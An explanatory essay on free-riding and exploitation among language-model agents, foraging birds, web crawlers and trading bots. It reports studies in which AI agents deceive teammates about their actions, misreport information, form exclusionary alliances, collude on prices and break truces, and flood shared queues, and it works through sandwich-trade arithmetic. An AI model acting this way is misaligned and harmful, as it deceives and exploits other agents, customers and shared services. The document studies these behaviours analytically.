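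Self-interested strategies also differed between models. Until the final round, Gemini's contributed far more often than the other models' did, so groups made up only of Gemini's self-interested strategies still did well. The equivalent GPT groups earned close to the minimum. A user who asks for a self-interested agent may therefore get a free-rider or a fairly reliable contributor, depending on the model.

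### One deceiver among three cooperators

GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues released in 2024, was an early test in which agents could talk to each other, unlike in the experiments described so far. Its agents share a resource, such as fish, that runs out if they take too much. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, smaller models consistently used it up. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* that the agents cooperated better when the prompt spelled out what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount.

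Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, studied how communication affects a group of agents when one of them is dishonest. Four agents share a supply of apples for 30 rounds. Each round, an agent either harvests, splitting the apples with the other harvesters, or cleans up waste and gets nothing. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners keep it level. Above 15 units, waste starts to reduce the supply of apples, and at 100 units none grow.

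All the agents run on Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, and the prompt gives some of them a character. Benevolent agents care about the others' payoffs as much as their own and don't want to deceive. Deceptive agents care more about their own payoffs and may mislead the others if that helps. Neutral agents try to earn as much as they can. The researchers placed a single agent of one type among three of another.

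| Agent placed among three benevolent ones | Messages allowed? | Its payoff per round | Each benevolent agent's payoff | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| Deceptive | No | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| Neutral | Yes | 1.50 | 2.39 | 8.67 |
| Neutral | No | 4.03 | 1.72 | 9.19 |

Messages nearly doubled the deceiver's payoff and cut each host's by about a third. In 43% of the rounds when it harvested, the deceiver told the group it was cleaning. Its hosts, whether benevolent or neutral, cleaned in 62–63% of rounds without messages and 71–78% with them.

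The group total rose because the extra cleaning kept more apples growing. When agents could send messages, the deceiver gained 3.37 apples a round and its three hosts together lost 2.28. The difference of 1.09 is extra production, and the deceiver took all of it as well as what the hosts lost. The deceiver's greed also helped the total because apples have to be picked. When honest agents could send messages, they cleaned so much that some apples went unpicked, and their group's total fell.

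The deceiver can still be a parasite even if the group's total is larger, because the with-and-without test counts only what the hosts receive. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not report results for groups of three, so the nearest comparison is with groups whose fourth member was neutral. When agents could send messages, which let the deceiver make promises, the hosts earned 2.39 each with a neutral agent and 1.38 with the deceiver. Without messages, the hosts did better with the deceiver, because the neutral agent took even more from them.

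### Why talk hurt deceivers in the two-player game

The same researchers found the opposite effect in a repeated two-player game where each player cooperates or defects. Both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each move has a 10% chance of being switched to the opposite move, so a player cannot tell whether the other defected on purpose.

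Without messages, a single defection could set off endless retaliation. Honest players used messages to agree to start cooperating again. After both players had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. The deceiver broke 84% of its promises to cooperate, and its partners responded by defecting.

Deceptive agents earned less than benevolent ones against every type of partner. Tirapongprasert and colleagues put the average payoffs into the replicator equation and found that deceivers died out when agents could exchange messages. Without messages, a population of deceivers could resist invasion in 26% of the payoff tables they resampled from their data. They did not run the equation for the four-player game, where a lone deceiver earned far more than its hosts.

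The main difference between the two games is whom a cooperator can punish. In the two-player game, a player who stops cooperating hurts only the partner who lied. In the four-player game, a host that stops cleaning lets waste build up for all four players, and it cannot keep the deceiver from harvesting.

The researchers also point to the public channel, where no single listener has to take on the burden of exposing a lie. This can be only part of the explanation, because every agent also saw a labelled record of who had harvested and who had cleaned. The hosts could have checked the deceiver's promises against this record, but they kept cleaning. A more capable model might have noticed the pattern and bargained over it, so the size of the deceiver's advantage may be specific to Gemma.

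### Whether better reasoning leads to free-riding

*Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, takes its title from the argument that better reasoning makes a model more likely to work out that keeping its tokens pays more in any single round, and to act on it.

The best evidence that reasoning can make a language model contribute less comes from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), which tested GPT-4o in a one-round, four-player game that doubled contributions. When the prompt made the model go through five or six steps of reasoning first, its rate of contributing fell by about 60%. With 15 steps, it contributed in only a third of trials. Asking it to reflect on its answer had a similar effect. Differences in training cannot explain these results, because every test used the same model.

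But the effect does not appear in every model. The average contribution of o3-mini rose with its effort setting, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, although free-riding was also most common at the highest setting. In Affonso's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39–40% of its choices with or without extended reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 29% without extended reasoning and 27% with it.

A good reasoner wouldn't always free-ride. Contributing can be the selfish choice when others can reward contributors, or will cooperate next time only with those who cooperate now. In the game with sanctions, o1-mini earned less than any of the direct models, so its reasoning didn't even serve its own interests. When the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5, its contribution fell to 1.4 of 20 tokens, though this was a single run. A player whose partners are all copies of itself gains nothing from a rule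 that tells every copy to keep its tokens.

Reasoning probably makes it easier for a model to find the textbook solution, contributing nothing, and the developer's training determines how readily the model acts on it. This would explain both GPT-4o's drop and the wide gaps between different developers' models. It also means that a more capable model isn't necessarily a worse partner.

### From games to deployed agents

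A model may also have learned the textbook solution before it starts to reason. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), a model describes the rules as a "classic game theory scenario" and writes that a self-interested player would contribute nothing, but then contributes $20 of its $100.

 

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found further signs of recall in the Qwen 2.5 family. Over ten rounds, contributions stayed level or rose at every model size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, whereas people's contributions decline. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but they did not contribute less in a known final round. Teo concludes that they recall how a type of game usually goes rather than reasoning through the rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in round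 ten doesn't fit this description, unless the model also recalled that move from a textbook.

Gupta and colleagues designed a game to make recall of standard games less useful. Their agents harvest a shared resource without a payoff table and have to infer the effects of overuse from their own results and those of others. Models still differed in how well they sustained the resource, so familiarity with standard games cannot be the only source of such differences.

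Instructions can outweigh a model's own tendencies. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large either a selfish or a cooperative character in a three-player game. With the selfish character, none of them contributed more than about 2% of the time. With the cooperative character, GPT-4o contributed far more when prompted in English than in Vietnamese. The deceiver in the apple-harvesting experiment also got its character from the prompt, so that experiment shows how well a deceiver can do but doesn't measure how often a model becomes one unprompted.

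Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues avoided this problem by not stating a goal in the prompt, but their prompt still contained hints. It showed each agent its accumulated payoff, and the sample history they published includes the agent's rank, which could suggest that the agents are competing. When they described the game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46% of decisions in a single run.

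A deployed agent usually has a goal, because it works for someone. Willis and colleagues give the example of many AI assistants using the same online service. Each can serve its user faster by sending more requests, but the service slows down for everyone if too many do so. An assistant that follows its instructions perfectly could still free-ride in this way. Games in which contributors must give something up also cannot reveal an agent that fails to help when it would lose nothing by helping.

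Harm of this kind has already occurred. Willis and colleagues cite crawlers that gathered training data for language models and sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some went down. The case shows that automated users can exhaust a shared service, but it doesn't show what a language-model agent would choose, because a crawler need not be one.

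## Living off what others find

In many groups, each member looks for its own food, customers or information, and there is no common pot as in a public goods game. An agent can still avoid the work of searching by waiting for others to find something and then taking part of it. Biologists call agents that search "producers" and agents that take from them "scroungers". A sparrow in a flock, for example, can look for seeds itself or watch its neighbours and hurry over when one finds some.

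### The producer–scrounger game

Barnard and Sibly described the choice between searching for food and scrounging it as a game in 1981. In 1991, Vickery and colleagues published a version that predicts how many members of a group will scrounge. In their model, a share p of the group's G members are producers, who search for food. Each find contains F items. The finder eats a items before anyone else arrives, then splits the remaining F − a equally with all the scroungers. Other producers are too busy searching to join in.

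There are (1 − p)G scroungers, so 1 + (1 − p)G animals share what is left of each find. If each producer makes one find an hour, the hourly intakes are

producer: a + (F − a) / (1 + (1 − p)G)

scrounger: pG × (F − a) / (1 + (1 − p)G)

A scrounger misses the first a items but gets a share of every find, while a producer eats only from its own. No animal gains by switching when the two intakes are equal. Setting them equal and multiplying both sides by 1 + (1 − p)G gives

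a(1 + G − pG) + (F − a) = pG(F − a)

Most of the terms cancel, which leaves aG + F = pGF. Dividing by FG gives the equilibrium share of producers:

p* = a/F + 1/G

Searching is therefore more common in small groups and when finders can eat a large part of a find before others arrive. If a find contains 20 items, the finder eats 5 before others arrive, and the group has ten animals, p* is 0.25 + 0.10, or 35%. This is not a whole number of animals in a group of ten, but the group can match it if each member searches 35% of the time.

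| Scroungers among the ten | Each producer eats | Each scrounger eats | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 18 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 26.3 | 14 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 8 |
| 7 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

In a group of ten animals, a lone scrounger visits nine finds an hour and splits the leftovers of each with only the finder. If nine of the ten scrounge, there is only one find an hour, and all ten animals share it. At the equilibrium, each animal eats 7 items an hour, compared with 20 if all of them searched.

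Producers would also eat 20 if the scroungers left, so the scroungers clearly harm them. It is less clear that the scroungers gain. A scrounger that cannot search would starve alone, but one that can would eat 20 by leaving. The game leaves out reasons to stay in a group, such as safety from predators.

The formula also assumes that only one find is available at a time. *Consequences of multiple simultaneous opportunities to exploit others’ efforts on free riding* (Dubois and Richard‐Dionne, 2020) replaces 1/G with k/G, where k is the average number of finds available at once. Scroungers then have to spread out, which leaves more for each finder. With two finds at once, the share of producers in the example rises from 35% to 45%.

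Over a longer period, scrounging may protect the food supply. *Scrounging by foragers can resolve the paradox of enrichment* (Toyokawa, 2017) models predators that play this game while their prey reproduce. In standard models, a richer environment for the prey can make both populations swing so widely that one may die out. Scroungers catch nothing, so they slow the predators' growth. With Toyokawa's example values, both populations always stabilized when the finder's share was 48%, but not when it was 52%.

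### Tests with birds

*Experimental evidence that group foragers can converge on predicted producer–scrounger equilibria* (Mottley and Giraldeau, 2000) tested the game on three captive flocks of spice finches. The apparatus ensured that each bird was either searching or scrounging at any moment, as the game requires. As the number of scroungers rose, they each ate fewer seeds per second, while the producers' intake fell slightly or not at all. When the birds could switch roles, the flocks reached the predicted proportion of scroungers after five to eight days. The birds did this by changing their behaviour, so a group can reach the equilibrium without generations of natural selection.

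The producer-scrounger game does not fit every flock. *A test of the producer-scrounger foraging game in captive flocks* reports that Barnard and Sibly's own house sparrows did the opposite of what the game predicts. Scroungers ate as well as producers when scroungers were rare, and faster than producers when scroungers were common.

*Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds* (Aplin and Morand-Ferron, 2017) studied five subpopulations of wild great tits at a feeding task that the birds had to learn. Larger subpopulations had proportionally more scroungers, which is consistent with the 1/G in the formula. But individual birds kept the same role for three years, and slow learners were more likely to scrounge. So some birds may scrounge because they are bad at searching, and the simple game ignores such differences in ability.

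### Copying what others have learned

Unlike food, information is not used up when a scrounger takes it. In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled a population in which some members learn for themselves and others copy. He found that copying can spread without raising the population's average success.

Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10 points and learning it takes 4, so a learner always earns 6. A copier spends nothing and imitates a random member of the previous generation. Between generations, there is a 20% chance that the environment changes and makes the old behaviour worthless. If x is the share of copiers and q is a copier's chance of being right, then

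q = 0.8 × [(1 − x) + xq]

The part in brackets is the chance that the imitated member was right, since learners are always right and copiers are right with probability q. When copiers are rare, q is about 0.8 and a copier earns 8. As copying spreads, copiers increasingly imitate other copiers, whose behaviour may be long out of date. When 62.5% of the population copies, both types earn 6, the same as each member would earn if everyone learned. At that point, copiers lose as much through mistakes as they save by not learning.

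A learner earns 6 however many copiers depend on it, so by the with-and-without test these copiers, unlike the finches, are not parasites. Some copying even raises average earnings, to about 6.4 when a third of the population copies. But copiers still earn more than learners at that point, so copying keeps spreading until the gain disappears.

The main reply to Rogers is that people and animals can copy selectively. Boyd and Richerson argued in 1995 that copying raises average success if it makes learning easier or more accurate. In 2007, Enquist and colleagues proposed a "critical" learner, which copies first, checks the result, and learns for itself only if the copied behaviour fails.

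Suppose checking takes 1 point in the example. In a population of critical learners, everyone ends up with the right behaviour, and only the fifth who copied something outdated must spend 4 points on learning. Their average score is 10 − 1 − 0.8 = 8.2, which is above 6. A blind copier among them scores 8, so blind copying cannot spread. If checking took more than 1.2 points, blind copiers would score higher and could spread again. An AI agent that copies a teammate's shortcut without testing it is in the same position as a blind copier.

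### Crawlers and the upkeep of Wikipedia

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and AI companies collect much of it with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. Somebody has to pay for the servers and bandwidth that deliver those pages.

In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024 (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). It attributed most of the growth to programs that collect images for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic.

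Bots are expensive to serve because they read obscure pages as well as popular ones. Slides from the Wikimedia Foundation describe two primary data centres and five caching centres, which keep copies of recently requested pages close to readers. People tend to read the same popular pages, so a nearby caching centre can often supply them. The obscure pages that crawlers also read have to come from a primary data centre. Based on the two percentages, a page view by a bot generates roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as one by a person.

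The extra load also leaves less room for surges in demand. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, and network traffic doubled. Some connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Mueller and colleagues say the foundation should have been able to handle such a peak, but crawlers had already raised the normal level of traffic.

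Some of this load may be avoidable. A Wikipedia editor responded that the foundation offers Wikipedia's text as a bulk download but had not offered one for its media files for over a decade, so companies had no approved way to get all the images at once. Mueller answered that crawlers also collect material that is available in bulk, probably because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site. A bulk download of the media files would therefore reduce the load but not eliminate it.

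Wikipedia also depends on visitors, because some of them become editors. Bots viewed its pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. That October, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier. One possible cause is the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. A University of Washington paper estimated that these summaries cut visits from search engines to Wikipedia by about 5% (Southern, 2026, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*), though Google disputes the measure.

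In its draft annual plan of April 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) described falling page views and rising bot traffic as "a structural shift". At its annual conference in July, it presented a strategy to keep Wikipedia from disappearing behind chatbots, which do not always send back readers, contributors or revenue (Claessens, 2026, *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?*).

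By then, AI agents were adding to the load from crawlers. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation released an investigation of agents that it attributes to OpenAI. The agents had made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, its database of facts, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). The foundation thinks they may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, also describes the agents' activity as only a possible cause of disruption.

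### Questions that people no longer post

On Stack Overflow, programmers ask questions in public, and the answers stay there for anyone with the same problem. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead gets help but leaves nothing for others to find. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which estimated that access to ChatGPT reduced activity on the site by about 25% within six months. The study compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, which makes it much stronger evidence than a falling count alone. Traffic to Stack Overflow has kept falling sharply since.

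Fewer posts are not necessarily a loss. If the site had already answered the missing questions, the chatbot saved everybody time. The harm comes when nobody publishes solutions to new problems. As with Rogers's copiers, the harm would appear only later, when software had changed and the stored answers no longer worked.

### A model of open-source software

Open-source software is code that anyone can use and modify, usually for free. Its maintainers often earn something indirectly, because people who read the documentation or report bugs may later hire them or buy a paid version. In "vibe coding", an AI agent chooses and combines open-source packages, and the user may never learn which ones it used.

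Koren and colleagues model the supply of packages. A developer first pays to write a package without knowing how good it will be, then decides whether to pay a further fixed amount to share and maintain it. The reward for sharing depends on how many people use the package directly. People who use it through an AI agent bring the developer nothing. In the model, AI also makes existing packages more useful, including to developers who build new ones.

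The table shows the results when AI handles 70% of use, calculated from the paper's formulas and its preferred values.

| Change from a world without AI | Only developers use AI | All users use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | 0% | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

Developers work more cheaply and still earn their usual reward when only they use AI. When everyone uses it, their reward falls by 70%, while the cost of developing software falls by only about 12%.

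Payment could reverse the result. For as many projects to start as before, people who use packages through AI would have to bring in 84% as much income as direct users, or 84% of maintainers' income would have to come from sources that do not depend on how people use the software, such as grants. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI platforms share subscription income with maintainers according to use, as Spotify does with musicians.

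The 84% threshold keeps the number of projects from falling, but users can be better off with fewer projects if AI makes each package more useful. By the same formulas, users break even when AI-mediated use brings in about 35% as much as direct use. If AI made software about 2.2 times as useful, rather than the 1.5 times that the preferred values imply, users would break even with no payment from AI-mediated use.

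The model also holds the cost of sharing and maintaining a package fixed, although AI agents could lower it by writing documentation and fixing bugs. If AI also cut that cost by 70%, the formulas would give as many shared packages as before and leave users no worse off. But AI can also add to maintainers' work. The maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, said that 20% of the security reports he received in 2025 were AI-generated junk.

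The best example of the predicted decline is Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages. Its downloads have risen steadily, but its creator reports that visits to its documentation have fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. This fits the model well, but Tailwind is only one project, and it relied heavily on visitors to its website. Projects whose maintainers are paid by a large company are less exposed. The paper's title is therefore too strong as a general forecast, because the collapse follows only if maintainers' income depends on direct use and nothing replaces it.

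### What AI systems give back

AI systems also return value to the people whose work they use. Wikipedia editors and open-source developers, for example, can use many chatbots for free. Koren and colleagues cite field experiments in which coding assistants raised productivity by 26–56% and a study of 170,000 developers that associated AI use with 3.6% more code contributions per quarter. More contributions do not always mean more useful software, but these findings are some evidence that open-source projects also benefit from AI.

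AI companies can also pay for the content they use. The Wikimedia Foundation sells high-volume access to its content through its Wikimedia Enterprise service. *Mining the commons* argues for a levy on all high-volume AI use of Wikipedia, with part of the money reserved for smaller language editions and support for contributors. It also proposes capping the share of the income that comes from any one company, so that Wikipedia does not depend on a single customer.

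Whether AI systems are parasites depends on whom we count as the host. If the host is everyone who uses shared knowledge, the time that chatbots save could easily outweigh the foundation's server bills. If it is only the volunteers and maintainers, free tools count as a benefit only to the extent that these people use them, and payments matter much more. A loss to the maintainers could eventually harm the users too.

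For Wikipedia, researchers would need to measure the cost of the bandwidth and staff time that AI traffic uses, minus what AI companies pay. They would also need to compare the number of new editors and edits on similar pages with and without AI summaries in search results. For Stack Overflow, they would count the new and useful answers people publish on any site, since contributors may have moved elsewhere. For open-source software, they would have to link the packages that AI agents load to the maintainers' income and output over several years. AI coding platforms could easily supply the package data because they can already identify which packages their agents use.

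## Taking value through contests and trades

Unlike scroungers, who save effort by letting others search, some agents work hard and spend resources to capture existing value instead of creating new value. Economists call this rent-seeking. A typical example is a firm that hires lobbyists to win the only licence to import a product. The lobbyists may work long hours, but their work doesn't increase the country's supply of goods.

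### How much a contest wastes

Gordon Tullock (1980), in *Efficient Rent Seeking*, modelled such a contest as a kind of lottery. Several rivals want a prize worth V. Each decides how much to spend, its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and losers get nothing back. A rival that spends x while the others together spend Y can expect to gain

V × x / (x + Y) − x

Another dollar is worth spending if it raises the first term by more than a dollar. That term rises at the rate V × Y / (x + Y)², so the best choice of x is the one that makes this rate equal to 1. If n equal rivals all spend x, then Y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. This gives

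V(n − 1)x / (n²x²) = 1, so x = V(n − 1) / n²

Together, the n rivals spend V(n − 1)/n. For a prize of $100:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend | Each can expect to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| 5 | $16 | $80 | $4 |
| 10 | $9 | $90 | $1 |

If all the rivals halved their spending, their chances of winning would stay the same and they would all be better off, but a rival that cut its spending alone would be worse off.

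Rivals waste less when they are unequal. If the prize is worth $100 to one and $25 to the other, the same reasoning gives total spending of only $20, because the weaker rival has little reason to fight. Some spending, such as a bribe, isn't itself wasted because it only moves money to an official, although people may then waste effort competing for the official's job.

The rivals compete with each other, since each would do best alone. The host, if there is one, is whoever supplies the prize. In the licence example, the customers supply it by paying more because only one firm may import the product.

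### Where talented people go

William Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, argued that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in what those people do. Enterprising people go wherever the rules offer wealth and prestige. In imperial China, ambitious men spent years studying for the examinations that led to government office. Holding office could make them rich, partly through corruption. In ancient Rome, land, moneylending and politics were respectable sources of wealth, while trade was not.

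Baumol illustrated his argument with historical examples but didn't measure anything. A year later, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny found that countries with more engineering students grew faster and countries with more law students grew more slowly. This fits Baumol's argument, but it is only a correlation, and lawyers do productive work too.

*Predator or Prey?* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2003) models economies in which entrepreneurs can either produce or run "parasitic enterprises", such as extortion rackets, that live off producers. A simplified example shows how an economy can get stuck with many of these predators. Suppose there are 100 entrepreneurs and each producer makes $100. Each predator looks for one producer to take $60 from. No producer pays twice, so once predators outnumber producers, some predators find nobody to rob.

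| Predators | Producers keep, on average | Predators get, on average | Average income of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | – | $100 |
| 20 | $85 | $60 | $80 |
| 40 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| 50 | $40 | $60 | $50 |
| 60 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| 80 | $40 | $15 | $20 |

With fewer than 40 predators, producing pays better, so predators switch to it until none are left. Between 40 and 60, predation pays better, so more people take it up. Above 60, victims are too scarce, so some predators go back to producing. The economy ends up with either no predators and an average income of $100, or 60 predators and an average income of $40. If a crackdown removes ten of the 60, their number soon returns to 60. If it removes more than 20 at once, fewer than 40 are left, and they switch to producing.

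The producer–scrounger game has only one such resting point, because each extra scrounger makes scrounging less rewarding. In this example, the first predators don't interfere with each other, but they make production less profitable. The numbers are invented, and the original model also includes industrial growth, but in both cases predation encourages more predation.

### A sandwich trade

People can trade through automated exchanges on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Such an exchange holds a pool of two assets and sets the price by a formula, often one that keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and $200,000. The product is 20 million, and the price starts at $2,000 per ether.

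A trader who pays in $20,000 raises the pool's dollars to $220,000. The pool must then hold 20,000,000 / 220,000 = 90.91 ether, so the trader receives 9.09. But pending trades often wait in a public queue, where a bot can see them and pay to have its own trades processed just before and just after. This is a sandwich trade. Ignoring fees:

| Step | Pays in | Receives | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
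| Bot buys | $20,000 | 9.09 ether | 90.91 ether, $220,000 |
| Victim buys | $20,000 | 7.58 ether | 83.33 ether, $240,000 |
| Bot sells | 9.09 ether | $23,607 | 92.42 ether, $216,393 |

The bot gains about $3,607. The victim gets 1.52 ether less than they would have without the bot, a loss of about $3,030 at the starting price. The other $577 comes from the people who supplied the pool's assets.

The bot meets the definition of a parasite because it gains nothing without the victim's trade, and everyone else would be better off without the bot. Traders can limit the damage by setting a minimum amount they will accept. If the victim had insisted on at least 9 ether, the bot could have made at most about $220, because a larger first purchase would have cancelled the victim's trade.

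*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a case from May 2025. A trader spent 0.83 ether on a token called RATO and received about 157 million units instead of 167 million, while a bot took in about $128.

### How much sandwich bots take

Sandwich trades on Ethereum averaged more than 4,400 a day between October 2022 and September 2024, according to the same paper. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.79 million attacks on publicly visible Ethereum trades between July 2023 and June 2026, and the daily number fell sharply over that period. The share of trades that passed through the public queue also fell, from 60% to less than 20%, as traders switched to private routes.

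Sending trades privately does not always protect traders. Heimbach and colleagues found 28 million sandwich attacks on Solana, a blockchain with no public queue. The attacks earned 8,631 bots a net profit of $345 million, while attacks on private trades on Ethereum earned only about $255,000. At first, some of the computers that process Solana's trades seem to have leaked information. Later, trading apps appear to have been the main source of leaks. The study leaves out occasional attackers because it counted only bots with at least 100 attacks, most of them profitable.

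Victims of sandwiching can lose more than attackers gain. For private trades on Ethereum in November and December 2024, *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) puts victims' losses at $409,237 and attackers' profits at $293,786. But sandwiching is not inevitable. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) examined networks that process trades on Ethereum's behalf and keep their queues of pending trades private, and found no sustained attacks on them.

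### Useful trades and wasteful races

Some income that looks like rent-seeking pays for useful work. Lobbyists can give legislators facts they need, and traders who exploit price differences make prices more accurate. If nobody sandwiches the purchase in the example, it leaves ether at $2,420 in this pool while other exchanges still charge $2,000. A different bot can then buy 9.09 ether elsewhere for $18,182 and sell it to the pool for $20,000, which brings the pool's price back to $2,000.

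This bot earns $1,818 without changing what the first buyer received, and the next buyer gets a fair price. The money comes from the pool's suppliers, who would otherwise have kept what the first buyer overpaid. Whether everyone else is better off overall depends on how much later traders gain from the corrected price. Some Ethereum services auction the right to make such trades and return part of the proceeds to the user. However, Heimbach and colleagues traced some sandwich attacks to information these auctions revealed.

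When news makes a share's quoted price out of date, fast traders race to trade at the old price before the firm that quoted it can cancel. Correcting a price is useful, but correcting it a few millionths of a second sooner is worth almost nothing to anyone except the winner of the race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) studies these races using messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts and so show who lost as well as who won.

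They found about one race a minute for each large company's shares. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume. Firms that quote prices protect themselves by offering everyone slightly worse terms, so ordinary investors bear part of the cost. The researchers estimated that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that the races were worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

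The $5 billion is the prize, extrapolated from one exchange, not what firms spent on faster equipment. In Tullock's model, six equal rivals would together spend five-sixths of it, or about $4.2 billion. The winner of a race is parasitic on the firm whose outdated quote it exploits, but is only a competitor to the other racers.

### AI agents in a crowded queue

Language-model agents can also waste effort by competing for a fixed prize. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted.

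This was congestion, not parasitism, because each agent would have done better with nobody else in the queue. Agents that run on the same model are especially prone to congestion, since they tend to choose the same tactic at the same time. Anthropic suggests giving them a forum where they can agree on rules.

Talking can also help some agents shut out others. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents A, B and C queued for one processor. Each had a six-hour job followed by a four-hour job, and only 20 hours were available at a price they could afford. An agent that finished a job could move another agent to the front of the queue.

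B was next in line after A, but in four of six trials A moved C ahead of it. C returned the favour in four trials, once explaining that this would "solidify a powerful alliance". When such favours were free, A and C tended to use up all 20 hours, and B finished nothing. Without them, each agent would have finished only its first job. The alliance therefore raised the total from three jobs to four, but B lost the one it would have finished. A and C were competitors who cooperated with each other, and neither was living off B.

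### Bargaining with private information

Huang and colleagues also had a seller and a buyer negotiate for up to ten rounds. In one version, the item cost the seller 70 and the buyer was willing to pay up to 150, so a deal would give them a gain of 80 to divide. When the seller knew the buyer's limit, it got up to 68% of this gain. In another version, with different prices, it got up to 56%.

This is hard bargaining, since the buyer still kept about a third of the gain and would have had none of it without the seller. The harm could be greater when the seller knew less. In the first version, when the seller knew only that the buyer was in a hurry and had no other supplier, the two almost never reached a deal, so both lost.

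In another game, one drone knew the value of every target and reported these values to a second drone, which chose first. The prompt asked both to put the team's score ahead of their own. The informed drone misreported 56% of the values on average. In the example Huang and colleagues give, it scored 8 points and its partner scored 4, though two column headings in the example appear to be swapped.

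With honest reports, those scores would have been reversed, so the lies moved 4 points from the partner to the informed drone and left the team's total unchanged at 12. But the partner would have scored only about 2 by picking targets at random, so it was still better off with a dishonest informant than with none. The informed drone therefore doesn't count as a parasite under the with-and-without test, even though its lies harmed the partner.

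### The vending-machine market

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, gives agents more ways to exploit each other. Usually, four agents run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They can email each other and trade inventory, and each is scored on its own profit. *Andon Labs* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's test report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes a prompt that threatened underperforming agents with shutdown.

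In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), Li, Acquisti and colleagues analysed 2,583 emails that 13 models sent in 20 runs. They classified 12.6% as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude. False claims made up about 65% of the misaligned emails and collusion about 21%.

These figures do not show how often agents exploited each other. Summaries of the agents' reasoning were available for 218 flagged emails and confirmed a bad intention in only 33 of them. They confirmed one in almost none of the false claims, many of which may have been careless mistakes. For example, an agent could have used its banking tool to check any of the 137 false claims about payments. Li and colleagues found no evidence that stronger models exploited weaker ones. To show parasitism, they would also have to trace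 what the recipient of an email did next and what it lost.

One clearer case comes from a TechCrunch account, quoted in Reece (2026), of a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol and its rivals were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. The agreement was collusion against customers, but breaking it was closer to what biologists call cheating, because Sol benefited from its rivals' restraint without keeping to the agreed price itself. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 such truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model.

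Agents can also collude without being able to talk to each other. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents that all had the same costs. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and without one they matched each other's prices through public listings. Huang and colleagues found less consistent results with three sellers. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with a plain prompt, in none when the prompt advised sellers to value long-term returns, and in three when it also gave them a patient character.

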